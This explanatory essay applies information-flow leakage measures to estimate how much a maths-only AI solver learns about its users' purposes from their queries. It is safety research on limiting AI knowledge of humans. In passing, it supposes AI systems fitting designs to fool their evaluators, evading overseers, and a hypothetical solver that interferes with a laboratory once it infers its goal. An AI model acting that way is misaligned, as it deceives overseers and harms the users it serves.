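# Measuring How Much an AI Solver Learns About Its Users' Goals From the Problems They Send

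## How problems reveal the people who pose them

A domain-restricted AI works in one technical field, such as mathematics, and has little or no knowledge of people. Some AI safety researchers expect such a system to be easier to trust than one that also understands its users. But users have reasons for choosing the problems they send. Someone who keeps sending equations for the spread of an infection probably cares about an epidemic, and a capable enough reader could work that out from the equations alone.

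Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, can measure such leaks in bits. It usually deals with secrets like passwords and ballots, which have definite values and leak through a program the analyst can study. With a domain-restricted AI, the secret is a human purpose, and the observer is the AI itself, here called the solver, which has to read each problem in order to solve it. The query stream is the ordered sequence of problems the solver receives.

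### Why anyone would want an AI that knows nothing about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a post for other safety researchers, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for more work on AI systems that don't use human models. A human model is any representation inside an AI of what people want, think or do. Much of the work on safe AI relies on such a model, because the AI learns what people value from their behaviour, stated preferences or approval, and then tries to act on those values.

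Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about checking the AI's work. Suppose engineers ask an AI to design the public transport of a new city. They first try it on invented city data, read the designs and the supporting arguments, and like what they see. If the AI has a model of transport but not of people, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have fitted the design to the engineers' taste. The engineers would struggle to notice, because they are judging the design by that same taste. Removing the human model doesn't fully solve the problem. Engineers who reject every design that looks wrong, and adjust the system until the designs look right, are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, since it acts once per round of debugging, while an AI with a human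 model can optimise for approval every time it searches for an answer.

Bugs are another reason to limit what an AI learns about people. Even a team with a correct theory of safe AI may implement it badly, and a fault changes how the system's behaviour depends on what it knows. If the system ends up maximising the wrong thing without limit, it is better for that thing to be puzzle solving than something close to human welfare. A sign error would make a puzzle solver bad at puzzles, but it would make a system aimed at human welfare work against whatever people care about most. Manipulation is also a concern, because a system that can predict what its overseers will overlook has much of what it needs to evade them.

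That last argument applies less directly to the query stream than the other two, because a solver that has guessed its user is building a battery has learned a purpose, not a psychological model of the user. Each of the other two involves mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Kumar and Garrabrant want it to be low between the AI's outputs and the judgement of the people who audit them, and between the AI's knowledge and human preferences, but they don't estimate either quantity.

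They also concede that designers can't keep all of this information out. Even tasks that look independent of people, they write, "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". A transport system is for people to use, so it is hard to specify the task without describing them. An abstract puzzle carries subtler traces of the person who designed it, especially if it is a human problem in disguise.

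Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, turned the idea into a concrete proposal in 2020 and called it STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from those fields. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a model, to make sure its reasoning stays within those fields. Hubinger expected such a model to be much less able to trick people, and thought that solving problems like protein folding could bring enough economic gain to justify building it.

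Hubinger listed several weaknesses in the proposal. The best possible STEM solver would probably still acquire goals at odds with ours, so safety depends on keeping such goals from forming in the model, and the model's ignorance of people may make that easier. A model that thinks only about mathematics might build another model that also thinks about other subjects. And a STEM AI can't help to align later AIs with human wishes, because that work requires thinking about humans. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah doubt the general approach. Christiano is wary of plans that depend on hiding facts from an AI, and Shah objects that a useful AI needs many bits of information about what people want.

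Hubinger's safeguards act on the training data and the model's internal reasoning. The problems people send once the model is in use also give it information, which filtering the training data cannot remove.

Newer designs for non-agentic AI, meaning AI that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own, would let the AI model people's plans and deceptions but give it no stake in the outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed one such design, the "Scientist AI", and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analysed a version of it. Such a system would treat a clue to the user's goal as more evidence to explain. The clue is a safety failure only in designs that rely on the AI not knowing its users' goals.

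### One laboratory, one problem

Useful systems leak confidential information. An election has to publish a tally, and anyone who reads the tally learns something about the ballots. The field's textbook, *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* by Alvim and five co-authors (2020), starts from this conflict between what a system must do and what it should keep confidential. Perfect secrecy is usually impossible, so the aim is to define precisely what makes a leak small enough to tolerate.

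*A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) describes a method that treats a system as a device that takes in a secret and produces an observable output. An observer starts with some beliefs about the secret, sees the output, and revises those beliefs by Bayes' rule. The leak is the change in how much the observer knows. Here the observer is the solver. Security researchers call the observer the adversary, but the mathematics doesn't require it to be hostile.

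In an invented example, a laboratory sends one problem to a solver that does only mathematics. The laboratory is working on a vaccine, a battery, a rocket or codebreaking, and this purpose is the *secret*, the unknown whose disclosure is being measured. Before the problem arrives, the solver gives each purpose a probability of 1/4, and these probabilities are the *prior*. In *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) allow a prior to describe either a random procedure that picks the secret or whatever the observer knows about the population the secret comes from. An even split describes a solver that knows the four possibilities and has no reason to favour any of them.

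The problem belongs to one of three fields: optimisation (O), differential equations (E) or number theory (N). The purpose affects which field is likely.

| Purpose | O | E | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Battery | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Rocket | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Codebreaking | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

A table like this is a *channel*. Each row is a possible secret, each column is a possible observation, and each entry is the probability of that observation given that secret, so every row adds up to 1. A vaccine team is as likely to send an optimisation problem as a differential equation and never sends number theory. The battery and rocket rows are identical.

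Suppose a differential equation arrives. For each purpose, the solver multiplies the prior by the entry in column E:

- Vaccine: 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8
- Battery: 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16
- Rocket: 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16
- Codebreaking: 1/4 × 0 = 0

The four products add up to 1/2, the overall probability of receiving a differential equation. Dividing each product by 1/2 gives the solver's revised probabilities, called the *posterior*: 1/4 for the vaccine, 3/8 for the battery, 3/8 for the rocket and 0 for codebreaking.

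The solver has ruled out codebreaking. Its belief in the vaccine hasn't changed, because a vaccine team sends differential equations exactly as often as the four purposes do on average. Battery and rocket have both become more likely and are still equally likely. They would stay equal however many problems the laboratory drew from this table, because the table gives the same frequencies for both. A number theory problem would have identified the purpose as codebreaking, because only the codebreaking row has anything in that column. A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and picking out one of four equally likely purposes takes two such questions. The number theory problem would therefore have given the solver two bits, which is all the information needed to identify the purpose.

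How much leaks therefore depends on which problem arrives. Soares and colleagues distinguish a static measurement, which covers every possible run of the system, from a dynamic one, which covers only the run that took place. A developer deciding whether to deploy a solver needs the static measurement, while a monitor that can cut off the stream of queries when too much has leaked needs the dynamic one.

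The example also assumes that the solver knows the table. Analysts normally assume, as Alvim and colleagues do, that the observer knows the channel, which is prudent in security engineering, where it is better to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one. But a solver with no knowledge of people wouldn't have this table and might not know what a vaccine is. To calculate the posterior above, it would already have to know how laboratories choose their problems, which is some of the knowledge that the design tries to keep out.

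### Content, choice and order

The laboratory's table records only the field each problem belongs to. A real query stream reveals more, through the content, choice and order of the problems. A laboratory would have to protect each of these differently, so it helps to consider them separately.

Content is whatever is written in the problem. A differential equation might have variables named "susceptible" and "infected", or a constant that any engineer would recognise as the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface. A careful laboratory can remove many of these clues by renaming variables and rescaling constants.

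Even when a problem has been cleaned down to an equation in bare symbols, the solver still learns that somebody wanted this equation solved and not some other one. The columns O, E and N capture this choice in its crudest form. Over many requests, choice can be revealing even when no single request is. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a real case, in which other AI developers send large volumes of prompts to Anthropic's Claude models so that they can train their own models on the answers. One prompt of this type asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data, which could have come from any office. The purpose becomes clear when variations on it arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic also had the account records, whereas a solver might see only the prompts.

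The order of problems can reveal information when one problem depends on the answer to an earlier one. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents, AI systems that answer a question in several steps, some using private documents and some using the open web. A language model plays an outsider who sees only the web searches and tries to guess what the agent is researching. The model's instructions include an example in which the agent searches for a company's patient satisfaction rate for a particular quarter and then for a healthcare benchmark alongside the figure 87%. This order suggests that the agent found the company's rate between the two searches and that it was 87%. The inference would be much weaker if the benchmark search came first.

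An observer may be able to infer what a user wants without reading any text. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) considers an attacker who watches an agent's encrypted traffic and can see only which websites it visits, not its searches or the contents of the pages. The sequence and variety of those websites can still point to what the user asked for. A solver is better placed than this attacker in one respect, because it has to read every problem in full.

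The order of the problems doesn't always reveal anything about the laboratory's purpose. If the laboratory drew each problem independently from its row of the table, an optimisation problem followed by a differential equation would be exactly as likely as the reverse, whatever the purpose, and shuffling the problems would hide nothing. Research seldom works that way. A team that optimises over the solution to an equation has to solve the equation first, so the order of its problems can reveal something about its purpose.

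In principle, a single channel can represent all of this. A table with a column for each possible text covers content, and using a column for each possible sequence of texts covers choice and order too. The difficulty is filling in the probabilities. Ten problems, each from one of three fields, allow 59,049 sequences of fields, and nobody can list every text a vaccine team might send or say how probable each one is. An upper bound on how many bits a solver has learned about its users therefore requires either a proof that holds whatever the probabilities are, or probabilities obtained from assumptions about how people choose problems or from samples of what they send. The question is whether any of these methods gives a trustworthy bound.

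## Shannon leakage and min-entropy leakage

When the laboratory's differential equation arrived, the solver ruled out codebreaking and raised its belief in the battery and the rocket. There is more than one sensible way to turn its probabilities before and after the equation arrived into a single measure of how much it learned. Shannon leakage is the average fall in the solver's uncertainty. Min-entropy leakage measures how much better the solver gets at guessing the secret in one try. The two figures are often close, but for some query streams one is hundreds of times the other.

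### Average uncertainty

Shannon entropy measures uncertainty about a secret X in bits. For each possible value x, take the base-2 logarithm of 1/p(x), multiply it by the probability p(x), and add up the results:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Entropy is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to transmit the secret. Four equally likely purposes have an entropy of 2 bits. If the solver were already 97% sure that the purpose was the vaccine, and gave each of the other three a 1% chance, the entropy would be only 0.24 bits.

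An observation Y leaves the solver with a posterior, which has an entropy of its own. Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the average of these posterior entropies, weighted by how often each observation occurs. Shannon leakage is the difference between the two, also called mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

For the laboratory, the calculation needs the posterior for each of the three fields.

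| Problem received | Probability | Posterior: vaccine, battery, rocket, codebreaking | Entropy left (bits) | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 5/16 | 2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1.92 | 2/5 |
| Differential equation | 1/2 | 1/4, 3/8, 3/8, 0 | 1.56 | 3/8 |
| Number theory | 3/16 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The weighted average of the entropies is 5/16 × 1.92 + 1/2 × 1.56 + 3/16 × 0 = 1.38 bits. The solver started with 2 bits of uncertainty, so one problem leaks 0.62 bits on average. The solver learns almost nothing from an optimisation problem, and much of the total leakage comes from the occasional number theory problem.

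### One guess

The last column of the table leads to the other measure. Geoffrey Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, defined the vulnerability of a secret as the probability of its most likely value, which is an observer's chance of guessing it correctly in one try. Before any problem arrives, the laboratory's purpose has a vulnerability of 1/4. Afterwards the solver picks whichever purpose now looks most likely, and its average chance of being right is

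5/16 × 2/5 + 1/2 × 3/8 + 3/16 × 1 = 1/2.

The chance has doubled. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, so here it is 1 bit. Min-entropy itself is log₂(1/V) for a vulnerability V. Min-entropy and Shannon entropy both belong to a family of measures that Alfréd Rényi devised, and they are equal when all the values are equally likely.

Smith averages the vulnerabilities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the logarithms instead would give a leakage of 0.88 bits for the laboratory, but that figure would not translate directly into a chance of success. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) also proposed measuring the rise in vulnerability as a difference, which for the laboratory is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

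### Smith's two programs

When Smith wrote, most researchers in the field measured leakage with Shannon entropy. Smith objected that a leakage measure should help an analyst bound the threat, and that Shannon leakage doesn't do this when the threat is that someone will guess the secret correctly.

An observer's chance of correctly guessing a secret with H bits of Shannon entropy can be higher than 2⁻ᴴ. *Quantitative Information Flow*, a set of course slides by Gaboardi and Stoughton, gives an example with ten possible values and an entropy of about 2.44 bits. The most likely value has a probability of 0.5, while 2⁻ᴴ is about 0.18.

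Smith used two short programs to show that the same problem affects the uncertainty left after a leak. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (Ngo and Huisman, 2013) gives the figures for a secret S that is a 64-bit whole number, where every value is equally likely.

- The all-or-nothing program outputs S if S is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1.
- The nine-bit program always outputs the last nine binary digits of S.

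Both programs are deterministic, so the Shannon leakage is the entropy of the output. The all-or-nothing program outputs 1 with probability 7/8, which contributes 7/8 × log₂(8/7) = 0.17 bits. Each of the 2⁶¹ multiples of 8 appears with probability 2⁻⁶⁴ and contributes 2⁻⁶⁴ × 64 bits, so together they contribute 1/8 × 64 = 8 bits. The total is 8.17 bits. The nine-bit program has 2⁹ equally likely outputs, so it leaks 9 bits.

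An observer of the all-or-nothing program sees the whole secret one time in eight, while an observer of the nine-bit program always has 55 unknown bits and about a 1 in 36 quadrillion chance of guessing them correctly.

| | All-or-nothing program | Nine-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Shannon uncertainty left | 55.83 bits | 55 bits |
| Chance of guessing S afterwards | just over 1/8 | 2⁻⁵⁵ |
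| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

The nine-bit program leaks slightly more by Shannon's measure. The min-entropy figures follow from Smith's proof that, when a program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The all-or-nothing program has 2⁶¹ + 1 possible outputs.

Longer secrets make the mismatch worse. For a secret of 8k binary digits, Smith's version of the all-or-nothing program leaves about 7k − 0.17 bits of Shannon uncertainty. This uncertainty grows without limit as k increases, but the chance of guessing the secret correctly never drops below 1/8.

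Fano's inequality connects Shannon uncertainty to guessing by giving a minimum probability that a single guess is wrong. For the two 64-bit programs, it limits the chance of a correct guess to about 14% for the all-or-nothing program and 16% for the nine-bit one. The first limit is close to the true probability, but the second is far too high. Smith pointed out that nobody can tighten the inequality much in general, because programs like the all-or-nothing one come close to reaching its limit.

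Pasquale Malacaria, who had helped develop the Shannon approach, replied in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) that the argument depends on the prior. If the secret is never a multiple of 8, the all-or-nothing program always outputs 1 and reveals nothing, so the nine-bit program is more dangerous even for a single guess. Malacaria also proved that if one deterministic program leaks at least as much as another under every prior by Shannon's measure, it also does so by min-entropy leakage, and vice versa. The two measures can therefore rank two programs differently only when the programs' ranking depends on the prior.

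This is a fair point about ranking programs, though Malacaria concedes that such a prior may look pathological. But the point doesn't restore the guarantee Smith wanted, because under the uniform prior, someone told only that 55.83 bits of uncertainty remain still wouldn't know that the secret is exposed one time in eight.

### One revealing session in a thousand

A query stream can behave much like the all-or-nothing program. Suppose a user has one of 2²⁰ possible goals (just over a million), all equally likely from the solver's initial perspective. In one session in a thousand, the user sends a problem that fully reveals the goal, perhaps by including a project summary. The other 999 sessions reveal nothing about it.

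The solver begins with 20 bits of Shannon uncertainty and loses all of it one time in a thousand, so the Shannon leakage is 20/1000 = 0.02 bits per session. Its chance of guessing the goal starts at 1/1,048,576. After a session the chance is

1/1000 + 999/1000 × 1/1,048,576 ≈ 0.001001,

which is about 1,050 times higher. The logarithm of 1,050 is just over 10, so the min-entropy leakage is about 10 bits.

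Shannon leakage is the right measure for someone who cares about the total across many users. Suppose a thousand users with independent 20-bit goals each run one session. Before the sessions, the solver needs 20,000 bits to identify all the goals. On average, it learns one goal in full, so it still needs 19,980 bits afterwards. The 20 bits it learned average 0.02 bits per session.

Min-entropy leakage is the right measure for someone who wants to know how likely the solver is to identify a particular user's goal. That chance has risen about a thousandfold, which the Shannon leakage of 0.02 bits does not show. Another stream could have the same Shannon leakage if every session ruled out about 1.4% of the possible goals. The solver's chance of a correct guess would then rise by only 1.4%, and the min-entropy leakage would also be 0.02 bits.

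The solver learns nothing new in nearly every session, so the figure of 10 bits doesn't mean that it typically knows half of a 20-bit goal. The absolute rise in vulnerability is only 0.001. But the solver can recognise the rare session that reveals the goal. Smith made this point about the all-or-nothing program, whose observer knows when it has the secret and can wait until then to act. If a solver could do harm by acting once on a goal it was sure of, that rare session would matter far more than its small contribution to the average suggests.

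### Where Shannon's measure works better

Smith's paper contains a case where min-entropy leakage misses an obvious difference between two yes-or-no tests. Applied to the million goals, an exact test shows whether the goal is one particular goal, as a password checker shows whether a password is correct, and a halving test shows whether the goal is in the first half of the list. Each test has two possible outcomes, so each doubles the vulnerability from one in 2²⁰ to two in 2²⁰, a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. The Shannon leakage is 1 bit for the halving test but only about 0.00002 bits for the exact test, because the exact test almost always comes out negative and then rules out only one goal in a million.

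The difference appears over a series of tests. Twenty well-chosen halving tests identify the goal with certainty, while twenty exact tests raise the chance of guessing it to 21 in 2²⁰. Smith acknowledged that this difference raises a concern about how min-entropy leakage behaves when observations are combined.

Shannon leakage combines more neatly, through the chain rule. If the solver receives problem Y₁ and then problem Y₂, the total leakage is

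I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁).

The last term is the average leakage from the second problem, given what the solver has already seen. If the second problem only repeats what the first revealed, the term is zero. An analyst can therefore calculate the average leakage at each step of a query stream and add up the results.

The same procedure fails for min-entropy leakage. One exact test leaks 1 bit, and a second test, on a different goal, also leaks almost exactly 1 bit on average given the result of the first. But together the two tests triple the solver's chance of guessing correctly, so they leak log₂3, or about 1.58 bits, rather than their sum of 2 bits.

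Malacaria cites Nakamura's result that Shannon entropy is, up to the choice of unit, the only measure of observations that meets four conditions. The measure must depend smoothly on the observations' probabilities and never fall when an observation becomes more detailed. Its value for two independent observations together must equal the sum of their separate values. For two overlapping observations, the combined value must be no more than the sum of their separate values minus the value of what they share.

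*Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a "long standing debate" among security researchers over the two measures. Aarhus University's course slides *Quantitative security* (2025) present min-entropy as the consensus definition. Ngo and Huisman doubt that any single measure suits every case, and the examples support them. For a solver, a low Shannon figure is good evidence about the total leak across many sessions but weak evidence about what might leak in a single session.

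### What a single guess leaves out

Guessing entropy is the average number of guesses an observer needs when trying the most likely values first. For the laboratory, it falls from 2.5 guesses to about 1.8 after one problem. The measure suits an observer who can keep guessing, but it can understate a rare, severe leak, as Shannon entropy does. After the all-or-nothing program runs, an observer still needs about 7 × 10¹⁸ guesses on average, because the seven runs in eight that don't reveal the secret account for nearly all of that average. The nine-bit program leaves an average of 1.8 × 10¹⁶ guesses, so it again looks worse by this measure.

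Vulnerability has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the top guess. Braun and colleagues compare two channels, each with three equally likely secrets. Both raise the chance of a correct guess from 1/3 to 2/3, a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. The first channel splits the remaining 1/3 probability evenly between the other two secrets, while the second puts it all on one of them and rules out the last. With two guesses, an observer succeeds 5/6 of the time on the first channel and always on the second. The Shannon leakage is 1/3 of a bit for the first channel and 2/3 for the second.

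Min-entropy leakage can be zero even when the solver has learned something about the sender. Suppose we remove codebreaking from the laboratory's table and the solver begins 80% sure of the vaccine, with 10% each on the battery and the rocket. An optimisation problem raises its belief in the vaccine to 89%, and a differential equation lowers it to 73%. Either way the vaccine remains the best guess, so the solver is still right 80% of the time on average. The min-entropy leakage is therefore 0, although the Shannon leakage is 0.03 bits.

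This gap is serious for human goals because someone can know a lot about a goal without being able to name it exactly. Suppose the million goals fall into 1,024 research areas with 1,024 projects each, and every session reveals the area and nothing more. The solver's chance of naming the exact project is then 1/1,024, and the min-entropy leakage is 10 bits, almost the same as for the stream that reveals everything once in a thousand sessions. But here every session reveals whether the user works on, say, vaccines or weapons, which may be all the solver needs.

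Smith noticed the same ambiguity in a program that reveals all but the last three bits of a secret. An observer is always left with eight possible values, and the program's min-entropy leakage almost equals that of the all-or-nothing program. Which program is worse depends on whether the observer gets several guesses and on the penalty for a wrong guess. To capture such differences, *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) lets the analyst specify what each guess is worth, including guesses that are only close to the secret or only partly right.

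## Measuring leakage by what a solver could do with it

A query stream that always reveals the user's research area has almost the same min-entropy leakage as one that reveals the exact goal once in a thousand sessions. Which leak is worse depends on what the solver would do with the information.

In the 2012 paper by Alvim and colleagues, the analyst must write this down as a *gain function*, a table of payoffs with a row for each action open to the solver and a column for each possible secret. The entry g(w, x) is what action w is worth to the solver when the secret is x. An action can be a guess, such as "the purpose is the battery", or something the solver does. In that paper, every entry lies between 0, for a worthless action, and 1, for an ideal one.

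Before it sees a problem, the solver can do no better than take the action with the highest expected gain. That gain is the prior *g-vulnerability*:

V_g(X) = max_w Σ_x p(x) g(w, x)

After observation y the solver has a posterior and chooses again, perhaps differently. The posterior g-vulnerability is its best expected gain averaged over the observations:

V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y p(y) max_w Σ_x p(x|y) g(w, x)

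*G-leakage* is the rise from the first figure to the second. Multiplicative g-leakage is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, and additive g-leakage is their difference.

### Four aims for one solver

The simplest gain function equals 1 if the guess is exactly the secret and 0 otherwise. Its g-vulnerability is the chance of guessing correctly, so min-entropy leakage is a special case of g-leakage.

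Other gain functions reward the solver for less than an exact guess. If the secret is a number or a location, the gain can shrink as the distance between the guess and the truth grows. For the laboratory, an analyst might treat the battery and the rocket as similar and assign a gain of 1/2 for mistaking one for the other. To model a solver with k tries, the analyst makes each action a set of k secrets and assigns a gain of 1 if the set contains the right one. If the solver only cares about one property of the secret, the actions are the possible answers to a question about that property, such as whether the purpose is codebreaking.

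For the codebreaking question, the solver's best answer before any problem arrives is "no", which is right 3/4 of the time. After an optimisation problem "no" is right 4/5 of the time, and after a differential equation it is always right. After a number theory problem the solver switches to "yes" and is always right. Its average gain is therefore

5/16 × 4/5 + 1/2 × 1 + 3/16 × 1 = 0.9375.

The ratio is 0.9375/0.75 = 1.25, and its logarithm is 0.32 bits. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

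| What the solver wants | Best expected gain before | Best expected gain after | Multiplicative leakage | Additive leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To name the purpose in one try | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| The same, with half credit for confusing battery and rocket | 0.375 | 0.594 | 0.66 bits | 0.219 |
| To name the purpose in two tries | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 bits | 0.25 |
| To know whether the purpose is codebreaking | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.32 bits | 0.1875 |

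The channel and the prior are the same in every row, and only the solver's aim differs. The leakage in bits still varies by a factor of three.

Gain functions also distinguish the two streams that min-entropy leakage could not. Suppose the solver gains 1 for naming the right research area out of 1,024. The stream that always reveals the area raises the solver's expected gain from 1/1,024 to 1, a leakage of 10 bits. The stream that reveals everything once in a thousand sessions raises it only to about 0.002, a leakage of 1 bit.

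Payoffs can value some correct answers more than others. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) gives the example of an eavesdropper who uses the timing of network traffic to work out who is talking to whom. Finding a link between two suspects is worth more to the eavesdropper than confirming that there isn't one. Similarly, a solver looking for codebreakers could gain more from identifying one than from confirming that a user isn't one.

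### Ratio or difference

The 2012 paper gives the example of a database that holds 1,000 users' ten-bit passwords, each chosen uniformly at random. A program picks one user at random and publishes that user's identity and password.

An attacker who needs the whole database must guess 10,000 bits. The program raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, so it leaks 10 of the 10,000 bits and the attack remains hopeless. Another attacker needs to break into only one account, no matter whose. This attacker's actions are pairs of a user and a password, and the gain is 1 if the pair is correct. The best expected gain rises from 1/1,024 to 1, so the program leaks all 10 bits this attacker needs and the attack is certain to succeed.

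The multiplicative leakage is 10 bits in both cases, even though the second gain function describes its attacker accurately. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), used the example to argue for measuring the difference as well as the ratio. The difference is about 0.999 for the attacker who wants any account and less than 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ for the one who wants them all. They also describe a system whose vulnerability rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰. The ratio is 2³⁰⁰, but the difference is less than 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, which hardly anyone would worry about.

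The difference can mislead too. Rises from 0.000001 to 0.300001 and from 0.4 to 0.7 both give a difference of 0.3, but the first turns a negligible threat into a serious one. The ratio is about 300,000 for the first and 1.75 for the second. In a footnote, Alvim and colleagues tentatively suggest that a leak is significant only if both the difference and the ratio are large. That seems a sensible rule for reporting a solver's leakage.

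In some cases only the additive leakage is defined. Suppose the solver can interfere with the laboratory's work or leave it alone. If it interferes, it gains 1 if the purpose is codebreaking and loses 1 otherwise. If it leaves the laboratory alone, it gains 0. Before any problem arrives, interfering has an expected gain of 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, so the solver leaves the laboratory alone. It does the same after an optimisation problem or a differential equation, but after a number theory problem it interferes and gains 1. Number theory problems arrive 3/16 of the time, so the best expected gain rises from 0 to 0.1875. The additive leakage is therefore 0.1875, while the multiplicative leakage is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

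An analyst could remove the zero by adding 1 to every entry in the table, which doesn't change how the solver behaves. The expected gain then goes from 1 to 1.1875, and the multiplicative leakage is 0.25 bits. Adding 9 instead makes the leakage 0.03 bits. The ratio is therefore meaningful only when the gain has a meaningful zero point, as a probability of success does. The difference between the two expected gains is 0.1875 whatever constant the analyst adds.

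But the difference depends on the unit. Doubling every payoff doubles the additive leakage but doesn't change the ratio. The 2014 paper suggests measuring payoffs in money, so that additive leakage is the expected profit from an attack, which an attacker can compare with the cost of carrying it out. A solver that only reads the queries it receives has no such cost.

Simple subtraction can give the wrong leakage for a single session, as opposed to the average. The solver from the previous section starts 80% sure of the vaccine and drops to 73% after seeing a differential equation. Subtracting gives a leakage of −0.07, as though the solver had lost information by reading the problem. Soares and colleagues trace the error to using the old belief twice, first to choose the guess and then to score it. They instead score the old and new guesses against the same baseline, the best available description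 of this particular run, which here is the posterior. Both guesses are the vaccine, which has a 73% chance of being right, so the leakage is zero.

### How much the framework covers

The 2014 paper showed that Shannon leakage is an additive g-leakage. The solver's action is to announce a probability for every purpose, and its payoff is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. It does best by announcing its actual beliefs. For the laboratory, the expected payoff is −2 before the problem arrives and −1.38 on average afterwards. The rise of 0.62 is the Shannon leakage calculated earlier. Guessing entropy also fits, with an order for trying the secrets as the action and a loss of one point per try. The old debate over which measure is right therefore becomes a question of which task the observer faces. Few solvers would care about the task behind Shannon's measure for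 its own sake, since it has infinitely many actions and an unlimited penalty for giving the true purpose a probability of zero.

In 2019, Alvim and colleagues considered any rule that turns a set of beliefs into a non-negative number measuring how exposed the secret is, and imposed two conditions. Continuity requires that a tiny change in beliefs never makes the number jump. Convexity requires that if a coin toss decides which of two priors the laboratory's purpose comes from, a solver that sees the coin should do at least as well, on average, as one that doesn't.

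Every g-vulnerability that is never negative or infinite meets both conditions. Every rule that meets both conditions is also the g-vulnerability of some gain function, although that function may need infinitely many actions. The first claim holds because each action's expected gain, plotted against the solver's probabilities, is a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two secrets). The solver always takes the action with the highest expected gain, so the g-vulnerability is the upper edge of these lines, which is convex. The second claim holds because any convex curve is the upper edge of the lines that touch it from below, and each of those lines can serve as an action.

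Convexity follows from more basic requirements. If the analyst averages over observations, convexity is equivalent to requiring that an observation never lowers the average vulnerability, and also to requiring that processing an output never raises it. Any continuous vulnerability measure that uses averaging and never gives negative leakage is therefore a g-vulnerability.

The theorem excludes an observer who counts an attack as a complete success if the best guess reaches some fixed probability and as a complete failure otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 2/3 and the solver is exactly 2/3 sure of one of two purposes. It then sees a problem that has a 1/3 chance of identifying that purpose and otherwise leaves the two equally likely. By the threshold rule, the secret's exposure has fallen from 1 to 1/3, although the solver has only learned more. An ordinary gain function can still describe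 a solver that interferes only when it is confident enough, because its expected gain rises gradually from zero once its confidence passes the point where interfering is worthwhile.

An analyst who can't accept even one problem that fully reveals the user's goal can take the maximum over observations instead of the average. The laboratory's vulnerability is then 1, because a number theory problem identifies codebreaking with certainty.

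In economics, Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem, and they give axioms that identify all the valid measures. The average value of news in a decision problem equals additive g-leakage.

No known gain function produced α-leakage, a family of measures used in information theory. Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024), in *A Generalization of Axiomatic Approach to Information Leakage*, brought it into the gain-function framework by changing how the observer averages its gains. For instance, an observer might use the geometric mean, under which an even chance of gaining 1 or 4 is worth 2 instead of 2.5. *A Generalized Leakage Interpretation of Alpha-Mutual Information* (2026) uses the same kind of mean to define a different version of posterior vulnerability. The 2019 theorem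 covers all observers who maximise an ordinary expected gain, but a solver might not be one.

### Where an AI's gain function would come from

In security work, the gain function represents the adversary's goals and capabilities. An analyst who protects a bank knows roughly what thieves want and which tools they have, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a future AI system.

The leakage also depends on whose gains are in the table. Suppose the solver gains 1 from interfering with the laboratory if the purpose is codebreaking, and 0 otherwise. It will then interfere with every laboratory it meets. Its best expected gain is 1/4 both before and after the problem arrives, so the leakage is zero, even though the users are worse off than with the cautious solver. g-leakage measures how much the information helps the solver, so it misses harm the solver would do without that information. *Posterior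 vulnerability and leakage* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020), a chapter of the field's textbook, lets the choice of gain function depend on how much the secret matters to the people protecting it. A developer could therefore fill the table with the harm each action does to users. The g-vulnerability would then be the expected harm from a solver that always picks the action it expects to do the most harm.

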